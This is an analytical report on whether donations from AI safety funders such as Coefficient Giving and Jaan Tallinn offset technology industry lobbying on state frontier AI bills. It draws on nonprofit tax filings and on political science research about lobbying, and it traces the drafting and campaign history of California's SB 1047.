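# Whether AI safety funders' spending offsets industry money on state AI bills

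## Who funds AI safety advocacy and how the money reaches a state bill

Since 2024, several US state legislatures have taken up frontier AI bills, which target the developers of the most capable and costly AI models and the severe harms those models might cause. California enacted one of them, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois later enacted their own. SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports on their models and report critical safety incidents to the state. The groups that proposed and campaigned for it were nonprofits funded by grants and donations. One of them, Encode, had three full-time employees (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). OpenAI, which one Encode officer valued at half a trillion dollars, sought changes to the bill.

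People who followed these bills disagree about why they passed. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credited "a multi-year campaign" led by the legislator behind the bill and three nonprofits. Critics focus on the nonprofits' donors. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, for example, traced a Utah bill to groups with ties to two Democratic-leaning billionaires. The bills may also have passed for reasons that had little to do with the nonprofits' campaigning or the grants.

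The dispute is about whether safety funders' money offset the technology industry's. Safety funders here are the foundations and individual donors who pay for advocacy aimed at severe risks from AI. The best known is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz does most of his giving. Safety groups are the nonprofits that do the advocacy.

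### The route from donor to bill

A foundation or wealthy donor typically gives to a 501(c)(3), a type of US charity that can receive tax-deductible gifts. It can do research and brief officials, but it may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates. Groups that want to do more set up a linked 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some election work. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not deductible, and it does not have to name most of its donors publicly.

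The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research charity, followed this pattern. It had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, according to *California's Controversial AI Bill*, a Pirate Wires piece critical of the Center's role. In 2023 it created a lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which later co-sponsored SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill. The Action Fund's senior policy counsel told Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, that the Center had created the arm "partially" because State Senator Scott Wiener had contacted it, "and we wanted to have a vehicle that could do more direct policy work". So in this case the legislator sought help, and an organisation was able to provide it because of the donors' earlier grants.

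Linked nonprofits often share people as well as a name. Idealist's nonprofit jobs site profile, *Economic Security Project Action*, describes the organisation as the advocacy arm of a grant-making nonprofit, Economic Security Project. Teri Olle directs California work for both and is paid by both. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc*, the advocacy arm paid about 40% of Olle's salary, excluding benefits, in 2023 and about 60% in 2024, the year of SB 1047. The increase is consistent with Olle spending more time on lobbying, although the job covers much besides AI.

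A donor can also skip the charity and pay the 501(c)(4) directly. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives through a process run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the 2025 round, the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended about $434,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $772,000 for the Action Fund. Both grants were for "general support", which lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. An outsider can therefore seldom trace a particular dollar from a donor to a bill, but can establish that the donor kept a group running during the months when it worked on the bill.

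The advocacy group then spends the money on lobbyists, either employing them directly or hiring a firm. According to the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*, a lobbyist (officially a "legislative advocate") must register with the state after contacting decision makers more than 25 times in two months. The group brings a legislator an idea or a draft text. If the legislator agrees to carry it, attorneys in the Office of Legislative Counsel, which drafts all bills and amendments, put it into legal form. The bill then goes to one or more policy committees, whose staff write an analysis that sometimes identifies the main supporters and opponents. If the bill would cost the state money, it also goes to a fiscal committee. To pass, it needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate.

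Legislators can amend a bill at almost any stage. The legislator carrying the bill makes some of the amendments, often to win a committee's approval or keep an opponent silent, and other members can force "hostile" ones over that legislator's objection. Finally, the governor may sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a governor who dislikes a bill has great power over its contents well before receiving it.

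Safety groups have the most influence at the start of this sequence, when someone has to draft the bill. A company with little interest in drafting can wait and apply pressure later, as OpenAI did on SB 53. During negotiations, it wrote to Newsom's office urging California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Goldman that the change could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements.

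### What a bill sponsor does

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author. The sponsor is whoever developed the bill and pushes for its passage, often an outside group. This usage confuses people from elsewhere because "sponsor" in Congress means the legislator whose name is on the bill, as Micheli (2024) points out in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. Most states use the word as Congress does.

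According to a guide in the California Globe, a bill's sponsors decide whether they need lobbyists, whether to employ or contract them, and which legislator would make the best author, with back-up choices because the first often declines. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's official analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, names the Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode) as the bill's three co-sponsors. Pirate Wires, which criticised the bill, held that the Action Fund had in effect written it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post in favour of the bill, also credited the three co-sponsors with much of its detail and support. Because a critic and a supporter both say the bill's substance came from its sponsors, there is little reason to doubt it.

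Outside groups commonly sponsor bills in California. *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger 2022) examined the state's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of the bills introduced, and over 60% of those that became law, listed an outside sponsor. Sponsored bills therefore became law more than twice as often as unsponsored ones. The link held when Kroeger compared sponsored bills with similar unsponsored ones. But groups may choose winnable ideas and effective authors in ways the data miss, so the difference in passage rates is best read as an upper limit on the effect of sponsorship. The count of sponsored bills is probably too low, because naming a sponsor is optional, and staff and lobbyists told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that legislators often refuse to do it.

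Elsewhere, outside groups do much the same work without the title. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied bills drafted by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes pro-business laws across the states. Lawmakers were more likely to rely on its drafts when they lacked the time and staff to write their own, and especially when they already sympathised with business. Kroeger similarly found that California legislators used fewer group bills as they gained experience. Neither study covered AI, but few state legislators have staff who know how developers test models for dangerous capabilities, so a nonprofit with a drafted bill should have the same opportunity that business groups have had.

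In Utah, for example, Encode gave $10,000 to State Representative Doug Fiefia's campaign in January 2026, shortly before he introduced a frontier AI bill, the Washington Examiner reported. Encode and another safety group, the Secure AI Project, then commissioned polling on the bill, and Encode texted the results to voters en masse. The Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House to lobby. An Encode director said the group had worked with Utah policymakers "to help craft smart policy", but did not say who wrote which parts of the bill. In California, a committee analysis would normally answer that question. In other states, the evidence is weaker because it has to come from lobbying registrations, press reports and the groups' own statements.

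### The safety groups and their funders

Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode in 2020, said in 2023 that its main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Tax documents for 2024 record $125,000 from Hopelab, part of the same network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a further $516,000 in 2025. Encode's *Donate* page lists seven institutional funders but no amounts or individual donors, and it omits the Omidyar Network and Hopelab. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies, but accepts it from those companies' rank-and-file employees.

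The Secure AI Project is a 501(c)(4) that co-sponsored SB 53 and does not publish its donors. Its first tax return, which Siviq's *Secure AI Project* reproduces, covers 2024 and lists $195,025 in revenue, no spending, and one officer, chief executive Nick Beckstead, who was unpaid. Beckstead previously worked at Open Philanthropy for seven years, which critics emphasize, but this does not make Open Philanthropy a donor. The Washington Examiner's account of the group's links to Moskovitz relies on staff members' careers and identifies no grant. Tallinn is the donor whose support is on record, and the project was due to receive $520,000 from him in the 2025 round.

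The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had four employees in 2024 and revenue of about $3.6 million, five times its 2023 revenue, according to the tax data on Siviq. The public copy of its return omits contributors' names, so Tallinn's 2025 grant is one of the few known gifts. The return also doesn't show whether any Open Philanthropy money reached the Action Fund as well as its affiliated charity. It lists Nathan Calvin as senior policy counsel. Calvin was Encode's general counsel by the time of SB 53, so some expertise moved with him between the groups.

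Unlike the other groups that worked on California's AI bills, Economic Security California Action is mainly concerned with corporate power. It is the California operation of Economic Security Project Action, which the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes chairs and which had revenue of about $4.6 million in 2024 for all its causes nationwide. Economic Security California Action's *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State* is mostly about monopoly power and publicly owned alternatives to private markets, such as the state's own line of low-cost medicines. CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 provided for, suits that agenda at least as well as the bill's safety rules do. The Economic Security Project's *Funding Disclosure* (2022) names Hughes and the Ford, Kresge and Rockefeller foundations among the sister charity's funders, but the list is four years old and doesn't cover the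 advocacy arm. Few of these donors are strictly AI safety funders.

### Why Anthropic's money is a separate category

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also funds advocacy for AI regulation. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had given $40 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) tied to several pro-safety election committees. That is many times the annual revenue of any safety group described above. Adding it to the philanthropic money would make the safety side look well funded, and the comparison with industry would depend almost entirely on whether Anthropic was counted as a safety funder or as industry.

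There are two better reasons than size for counting Anthropic's money separately from philanthropic money. Frontier AI laws bind Anthropic, so unlike a foundation, it has a commercial stake in what they require. A rule it already follows costs it little and may cost a competitor more. Separating the money also avoids double counting. If Anthropic backs a bill that other developers oppose, its spending reflects a division within the industry, which is one of the rival explanations for the bill's success. The same dollars cannot also be evidence that philanthropy overcame the industry.

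Anthropic's own donations are easier to classify than those of its employees. Chief executive Dario Amodei and some Anthropic researchers have given their own money to committees in the Public First network, and Encode reports gifts from employees of every frontier AI company. Public First Action also has donors other than Anthropic. In June 2026 it said it had raised $80 million, of which Anthropic had given $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Most of the other donors are unnamed because a 501(c)(4) can pass money to election committees without revealing where it came from, a practice criticised in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

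### Three senses of "offset"

Someone who claims that safety money offset industry money may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

- **Matching dollars.** The safety side spent about as much as the companies did. Testing this takes lobbying reports, campaign finance filings and nonprofit tax returns for the same bill over the same months. The returns arrive late: the Secure AI Project signed its 2024 return on October 30, 2025, a month after SB 53 became law.
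- **Replacing dollars with expertise and drafting.** The safety side spent far less but gave sympathetic legislators text, research and staff time that they could not have produced themselves. Political scientists call this a legislative subsidy. Good evidence would be a group's provisions appearing in the bill and surviving into the law, or an author's account of having relied on the group. If the provisions disappeared in amendment, or if the author could easily have found them elsewhere, the claim is in trouble.
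- **Reducing fear.** Legislators worry that a company will spend against them at the next election, and money on the other side makes a vote for regulation feel safer. Here the order of events matters most. The money has to be visible before the vote, and there should be some sign that wavering legislators noticed it. A law that passed before any pro-safety election committee existed owes nothing to this effect.

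The rival explanations give safety money little or no role. The industry may have been split, with some developers accepting or supporting a bill that others fought. The bills may have passed because voters liked them. The Secure AI Project cited 91% support among both Republicans and Democrats for the Utah bill, in polling that the bill's supporters had paid for. Party control of a legislature may decide which bills get a hearing, and in Republican states the White House's opposition may matter more than lobbying. A governor may want a law, or a particular kind of law, for their own reasons. A bill may also pass because its sponsors have weakened it until the companies no longer object much, by dropping penalties, narrowing the list of developers it covers or granting exemptions like those OpenAI requested for SB 53.

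## What each side spends, and what research says lobbying buys

The accounts that both sides have to file leave little doubt that the industry has far more money than the safety groups, but they are much less useful for working out what either side spent on a particular bill. This makes it harder than it seems to check whether safety funders matched the industry's spending. Even an exact figure would not settle which side had more influence, because researchers who compared lobbying resources with outcomes in Congress found that the richer side won only about half the time.

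### The safety groups' accounts

The fullest record is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's tax return for 2024, the year it co-sponsored SB 1047. According to the data on Siviq, the Action Fund spent $2.39 million that year, up from $139,139 in 2023. About a fifth, $501,237, went to outside lobbyists. Outside lawyers cost $476,914, almost all of it listed as programme spending. This would be consistent with hiring lawyers to draft and defend a bill, although the return does not describe their work. Staff cost $570,202. The largest item, $765,098, was for other outside services, which could include polling or public relations.

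The Action Fund made no grants in 2024, so donors did not use it to fund the bill's other co-sponsors. It finished the year with about $1.9 million in cash, three times what it had at the start. Unless most of the gifts arrived after the legislature voted, the group could have spent much more on SB 1047 than it did. A lack of staff, time or willing legislators may have limited its campaign more than a lack of money did.

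The other safety groups' records are thinner, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Group | 2024 | Grant recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $3.58 million revenue; $2.39 million spent | $772,000 |
| Encode | $225,000 in two known grants ($125,000 from Hopelab, $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation) | $516,000 |
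| Secure AI Project | $195,025 revenue; nothing spent | $520,000 |

Encode's 2024 figure is a minimum because Encode had other funders. The table leaves out Economic Security Project Action because it works mostly on other subjects. Including its whole revenue would double the safety side's apparent size, though the group does an unknown, probably small, amount of work on AI.

The three grants in the last column add up to about $1.8 million. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, put the federal lobbying of four technology companies at about $50 million for the first nine months of 2025, or about $1.8 million every ten days. That total covers federal lobbying on all subjects and excludes lobbying in state capitals. It shows that the companies could afford to spend heavily on a state bill, but it doesn't measure how much they spent on one.

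### A comparison for California in 2024

The totals give little information about spending on a single bill, such as SB 1047. The Action Fund works on both federal and state policy, and its return does not break down its $501,237 in outside lobbying fees by place or by bill. It therefore paid outside lobbyists at most that amount for SB 1047, and perhaps much less.

The companies' reports have the same weakness on a larger scale. California requires an organisation that employs lobbyists to report its total payments and list the bills it lobbied on, but it does not have to report how much it spent on each. A hypothetical company that opposed SB 1047, reported $1 million in lobbying for the year and listed 40 bills would have spent $25,000 on SB 1047 if it divided its money evenly, a twentieth of the Action Fund's maximum. If it put half its money into SB 1047, it would have spent $500,000,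 equal to that maximum. Its public report would be the same in both cases. Because several large companies and trade associations opposed the bill, the industry probably outspent the sponsors, but nobody outside the companies can calculate by how much.

Staff costs are hard to compare as well. On a nonprofit's tax return, the line for lobbying fees covers only payments to outside firms. The Action Fund paid Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, $132,280 in 2024, and that sum appears under salaries no matter how much of the year Calvin spent on SB 1047. Companies have engineers and lawyers who work out how a bill would affect their products. Few people would call these employees lobbyists, but they may greatly shape a company's lobbying without ever contacting a legislator.

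A charity's studies of AI risk, or research that a company funds at a university, can supply the arguments for a bill years later without counting as lobbying. Trade association money, by contrast, is easy to count twice. A company pays dues to an association, which spends part of them on lobbying, so an analyst who adds the company's dues to the association's lobbying spending counts that part twice.

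A lobbying firm can also work for both sides, representing a safety group on one bill and a technology company on another. The safety group may benefit because the firm understands the company's reasoning and has good relations with the legislators it lobbies. But the firm's lobbyist may also be reluctant to fight hard against the kind of client that provides most of the firm's revenue. The disclosed fee would be the same in both cases.

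These problems make any precise ratio of industry to safety spending on a state bill doubtful, whichever side publishes it. It is still implausible that philanthropic grants matched the industry's spending. If the grants did offset the industry's money, it was because a dollar spent on drafting and expertise had more effect than a dollar spent on opposition, or because the opposition's spending achieved little.

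### Lobbying as free staff work

Political scientists have usually explained lobbying as an attempt to change how legislators vote. Some say interest groups in effect trade campaign contributions for votes, and others say they change legislators' minds with information, often about what their voters want. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, pointed out that lobbyists often behave in ways that fit neither explanation. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. The sums that supposedly buy votes are tiny. An earlier study of farm groups estimated the extra contribution behind a vote at $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Legislators also often seek out think tanks and public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer and few members to mobilise.

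Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbyists mainly give sympathetic legislators free work. A legislator cares about several issues and never has enough staff for all of them. A lobbyist specialises in one or two, and so can produce research, draft text, speeches and estimates of how colleagues will vote much faster than the legislator's office could. This help lets the office do more to act on the legislator's opinions without changing those opinions.

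The theory models a legislator's effort the way economists model a household budget. The legislator divides a fixed supply of effort between one issue and everything else in the way that gives the most satisfaction overall. Free help increases the supply. Suppose an office spends a quarter of its time on AI, and a safety group provides 40 hours of work on an AI bill. If the legislator keeps to the same proportions, the total time spent on AI rises by only 10 hours, because the office moves 30 hours of its own staff time to other bills. If the office spent three-quarters of its time on AI, the same help would raise the total by 30 hours. This is why, in the theory, lobbyists help their most committed allies most.

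Hall and Deardorff thought most lobbying resembles a matching grant, in which the donor pays only if the recipient also contributes. An outside group cannot introduce a bill or negotiate with other legislators, so its help is useful only if the legislator also commits staff and political capital. Matching reduces the effort a legislator needs to make progress on AI relative to other issues, so more of the help stays on AI.

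This theory is encouraging for small expert groups because it predicts that legislators will welcome like-minded groups that have nothing to offer at election time, and will work harder on the issue with their help. It could explain how an organisation with three full-time employees came to help write a state law. But Hall and Deardorff's paper is a formal model with no data of its own, and its assumptions come from studies of Congress. It also concerns legislators' effort, which does not always produce a law. In the model, lobbyists mostly avoid undecided legislators and never try to convert opponents, but a contested bill needs some of those legislators' votes. Companies can also help their own allies by drafting amendments or finding expert witnesses. A safety group may have an advantage only while companies give the issue little attention, or when legislators trust its expertise more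 because it has no product to sell.

### How often the richer side wins

The best evidence on whether money decides policy comes from a study of federal lobbying that began in the late 1990s. The researchers chose 98 policy issues at random, conducted more than 300 interviews, collected information on more than 1,200 organisations and followed each issue for four years. Most earlier studies had covered one issue or a handful, so a chance result could easily look like a pattern.

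*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an early paper from the project, confirmed that business groups spent more on lobbying. Corporations and trade associations averaged about $1 million, and citizen groups less than a fifth of that. Businesses were also more than twice as likely as citizen groups to have allies at the highest levels of government. Yet these advantages had almost no relationship with success. None of the correlations between an organisation's resources and its success reached 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

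The researchers then added up the resources of everyone on the same side of an issue. The side with the most resources got what it wanted between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on which resource they counted. The only advantage associated with winning was having allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee leaders. For a safety group, choosing the right author for a bill would therefore matter more than having a large budget.

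Leech and colleagues gave two main reasons for the weak results. First, rich organisations often work alongside poor ones, so the two sides of an issue are more evenly matched than their individual members. In a campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on telephone bills, for example, phone companies paid all the costs and consumer groups made the cause look less self-interested. In a campaign for AIDS drug funding, pharmaceutical companies each put in $5,000 and activist groups $500. Second, when an organisation sees a well-funded rival making progress, it brings in its own lobbyists and allies, and the rival's advantage disappears.

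Even a campaign with money and no organised opponents can fail. Nearly 100 groups supported repealing the telephone tax and no organised group opposed it. Only two House members voted against the repeal, but the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time. When the next Congress met, the budget surplus that had made the repeal affordable was gone.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) reported that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful lobbying efforts. About 60% of the campaigns it studied failed to change policy at all. Existing policy had a large advantage, but when advocates overcame it, the change tended to be substantial.

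These results are mixed for safety groups. Few states had a law aimed at frontier AI before 2025, so developers had the advantage of defending existing policy. A company could get most of what it wanted by stopping a bill in one committee or persuading the governor to veto it, while the bill's supporters had to win at every stage. Judging by the federal record, a group proposing a new policy can expect to lose more often than not, whatever its budget.

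A very large gap in resources may still hurt the poorer side. Most of the 98 issues had fairly evenly matched sides, and only 19 were badly lopsided. Defenders of existing policy were much richer in seven of those 19, and policy changed in just one of the seven. For groups seeking change, the predicted chance of success within two years rose from 17% when they were well behind their opponents in resources to 32% when they were well ahead. The position of the president's administration had a larger effect. When it defended existing policy, the chance of change fell from 24% to 6%. Governors differ from presidents but have a similar power to block bills, so these figures suggest that a governor's views could easily matter more than either side's lobbying budget.

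Much therefore depends on who is counted on each side. If the contest over a bill is between Encode and OpenAI, it is extremely lopsided. If other developers, unions or large civil society groups join the safety side, it looks more like the more even contests in which money predicted little. The correlations may also be weak because companies spend most when they expect a close fight, so heavy spending often accompanies the bills they are most likely to lose. A company's lobbying could affect every one of those bills without the effect showing up in a comparison of spending with outcomes.

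The interviews are also more than 20 years old. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues returned to the 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the original winners were still winning and whether business had gained ground on citizen groups. Technology companies were a smaller lobbying force in 1999 than they are now, and nobody has repeated the study on state legislatures.

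Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) studied the letters that members of Congress send one another to seek support for bills, which often list the interest groups in favour. They found that early on, an endorsement from a well-connected group helped a bill attract co-sponsors, especially among members who knew little about it. Later, the number of supporting organisations mattered more. By this reasoning, a respected expert group could help a frontier AI bill a lot at the start, but the bill would later need a broad coalition. Money can help build one, but a grant to a small nonprofit cannot create the members and reputations that unions and professional associations have.

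### Which legislatures use outside drafts

Hall and Deardorff's theory implies that outside drafts should do best where legislators have the least help of their own. Hertel-Fernandez tested this with the model bills of the American Legislative Exchange Council, or ALEC, which suits the purpose because it gives legislators no campaign contributions. A leaked ALEC document listed 231 state laws from 1995 that were based on its model bills. Hertel-Fernandez compared the number in each of 49 states with a survey of legislators from the same year. (Kentucky's legislature did not meet in 1995.)

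Hertel-Fernandez's statistical model predicted 14 ALEC laws in a state where legislators spent the least time on policy, and about two where they spent the most. The median state passed three. The model also predicted eight for the most conservative state and three for the most liberal. The two factors seemed to reinforce each other. Having the least professional legislature instead of the most professional one added 11 ALEC laws in the most conservative state but only three in the most liberal, and that smaller increase could be due to chance.

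Getting a model bill introduced is much easier than getting it passed, as three states that later took up frontier AI bills show. In 1995, legislators introduced 52 ALEC bills in Illinois, 41 in California and 37 in New York, some of the highest numbers in the country. Illinois passed 11, while California and New York were among the states that passed the fewest. Both have full-time legislatures with large staffs, and both were too liberal for much of what ALEC proposed, so it is hard to say which was the bigger obstacle.

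Safety groups in California and New York face only one of those obstacles. Their proposals are closer to what most legislators there already believe, but legislators who want a technology bill have staff who can help write one. The subsidy should be worth more in a state with a part-time legislature and few policy staff, provided that some legislators there are already worried about AI. Technical knowledge of AI could be valuable even in states with more staff, because few legislators anywhere have staff with that knowledge.

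The comparison with ALEC has limits. Business money funds ALEC, and about a third of all state legislators belonged to it when Hertel-Fernandez was writing. It pays for many of them to attend its conferences, where they meet company representatives and one another. A safety group with a handful of staff has nothing like that network. And the study compares 49 states in one year, so some unmeasured feature of states with weak legislatures might account for part of the result.

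Another political scientist, Lynda Powell, whose work Hertel-Fernandez discusses, has argued that interest groups have more influence in professional legislatures because seats there are worth more, campaigns cost more, and legislators need more from donors. Both arguments could be right, since they concern different resources. Expertise would then be most valuable in states such as Utah, and campaign money in states such as California. Companies in California could then use election spending to offset whatever the safety groups gained by drafting the bill.

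Model bills also make influence hard to trace. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, said he would take ALEC's ideas home, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

### What sponsorship adds in California

Kroeger estimated that 40% of California bills over two decades had an outside sponsor, while Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* reported a sponsor on 27% of the roughly 4,800 bills introduced in 2011–12. Both counts probably miss some sponsored bills, partly because legislators sometimes replace a bill's entire text in the last days of a session.

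KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* found that 116 of the state's 120 legislators carried at least one sponsored bill in 2013–14, and 20 carried ten or more. The two who carried the most were a Republican and a Democrat. Some legislators name even unpopular sponsors. For example, the analysis of a bill from 2001–02 names the R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company.

The safety groups' opponents can sponsor bills too, but so can groups that aren't wealthy. In 2011–12 the most common sponsors included unions and liberal public interest groups, such as those campaigning for civil liberties or animal welfare. The legislature's Democratic majority presumably welcomed their proposals.

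More recent figures also suggest that business does not dominate in Sacramento. CHPC's *Find out which lobbying groups get their way most often* (2024), a reprint of an analysis by the news site CalMatters, covers every organisation that took a position on at least 25 bills from January 2023. Unions and social justice groups usually got the result they wanted, while business, police and anti-tax groups were much less successful. A former Democratic legislator quoted in the original article (CalMatters, 2024) thought the many new Democratic members might be the reason. At the start of the session, 34 of the 120 legislators were newly elected.

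This lends some support to the view that party control matters more than money. But the analysis gives every bill the same weight, so a technology company that lost on 20 minor bills and stopped one that would have cost it millions would score badly, even though it won on the bill that mattered most to it. The threshold of 25 bills also excludes most organisations that work on a single subject, as the safety groups do.

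Much of the higher success rate of sponsored bills could come from groups choosing bills that are likely to pass, because legislators introduce some bills of their own mainly to make a point or to please people in their districts. Suppose that 40 of 100 bills are sponsored and that 50 become law, including 30 of the sponsored ones, which matches Kroeger's proportions. Three-quarters of the sponsored bills pass, compared with one-third of the others. If half of the 60 unsponsored bills never had a chance, then 20 of the remaining 30 pass, or two-thirds. Excluding the bills that never had a chance therefore removes most of the apparent benefit of having a sponsor.

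Kroeger's comparison of similar bills reduces this problem, but no record shows how promising a bill looked to the people deciding whether to back it. A sponsor's choice of author raises the same problem. Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that groups will seek out their most effective allies, such as committee leaders and members of the majority party. Those legislators would pass more bills than their colleagues even without outside help, so it is hard to tell how much the sponsor contributed.

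Sometimes a legislator seeks out the advocacy group. Scott Wiener approached the Center for AI Safety before it had a lobbying arm, so he was already interested in legislation when donors' money began to pay for work on a bill. If he would have introduced a frontier AI bill anyway, the money made the bill different or better prepared, and perhaps earlier. If he would have given up for lack of technical help, there would have been no bill without the money. The passage rates of other people's bills can't show which is true, but the drafting history of Wiener's own bills might, particularly if it shows which provisions came from the sponsors and which of those survived once the companies began to object.

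## California's SB 1047 in 2024: passed, then vetoed

SB 1047 was Scott Wiener's first full bill on frontier AI, and its history is better documented than that of most state bills. Its three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, helped it pass both houses of the California legislature by wide margins in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

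### What the bill required

The bill covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). SB 1047 would therefore have applied only to later, larger models.

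Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents and be able to shut down any model it controlled. The attorney general would have received the safety plans and could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required large cloud computing companies to identify their customers, and provided for CalCompute.

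### Who wrote it

Wiener told Lawfare that the idea came from startup founders and people at AI companies, who invited him to dinners and salons about AI safety. In September 2023 he published an outline, SB 294, to collect comments before introducing a full bill. It already had most of the main parts of SB 1047: safety testing, liability for developers, audits, customer checks by cloud companies and CalCompute. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* named one organisation he had consulted, the Alignment Research Center, and quoted its founder, Paul Christiano, but did not mention any of the three later sponsors.

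Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund said in a May 2024 podcast, quoted by Pirate Wires, that after publishing the outline Wiener "approached us and the other co-sponsors for help fleshing that out". Calvin said the Action Fund gave technical advice, but "ultimately Wiener and his staff made the final call" on what the bill included. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, repeated Pirate Wires' claim that the Action Fund had in effect written the bill, but he referred readers to Pirate Wires for the details, so his account is not independent confirmation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, by contrast, said in *In Support of SB 1047* that Wiener wrote the bill and revised it after consulting nearly every faction in AI.

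The published outline supports Calvin's account, although Calvin had a reason to play down the sponsors' role, since a bill looks better as a senator's work than as a lobbying group's. The main ideas were public before the Action Fund agreed to co-sponsor the bill, though the sponsors probably wrote much of the technical detail. The Center for AI Safety may have had some earlier influence, because Wiener contacted it before it set up the Action Fund. Astral Codex Ten credited Economic Security Project Action with the idea of CalCompute, which would mean that at least one sponsor had influenced the outline, but Wiener's office traced CalCompute to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud.

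Legislators and their staff then made large changes of their own. In June the Assembly privacy committee, which had its own expert staff, made the bill stricter. It removed an exemption that would have spared some models most of the bill's duties, and it required outside audits from 2028. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also helped expand the whistleblower protections after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published a letter asking for them, Local News Matters reported.

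By September 2023, Wiener had publicly committed to legislating, so some kind of bill would probably have existed even without donors' grants. The Action Fund's help most likely made the bill more detailed and technically sound, and ready to introduce by February 2024.

### The sponsors' campaign

The bill's sponsors contributed to the campaign in different ways. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, explained the bill's provisions online and testified for it in the Assembly. The Action Fund paid for a web page that urged supporters to contact their legislators. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Economic Security California Action brought a progressive agenda largely unrelated to catastrophic risk.

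By September the coalition supporting the bill extended well beyond its sponsors. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, listed as supporters more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, more than 70 academic researchers, several large unions and the National Organization for Women. More than 4,000 people had called the governor's office to ask Newsom to sign the bill.

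Grants to three small nonprofits could not have paid for support on this scale, and some of the unions had their own reasons to back the bill. SAG-AFTRA, for example, wrote to Newsom at length about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, which SB 1047 did nothing to prevent. Ball complained that many of the actors simply disliked AI, which, if true, helps explain how a technical bill from little-known groups gained powerful allies.

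The sponsors cited a poll in which 77% of California voters supported the bill, while opponents released one whose wording supporters considered badly biased. People from both camps then agreed on neutral wording, and that poll found 62% of Californians in favour and 25% against, according to Astral Codex Ten. It is the most trustworthy of the three because both sides had a say in the question, but it still measures reactions to a short description of a bill that many respondents had probably never heard of.

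### The opposition

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, over three times as many as supported it, according to a Senate analysis cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The opponents included Meta, Google, OpenAI, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, KQED reported.

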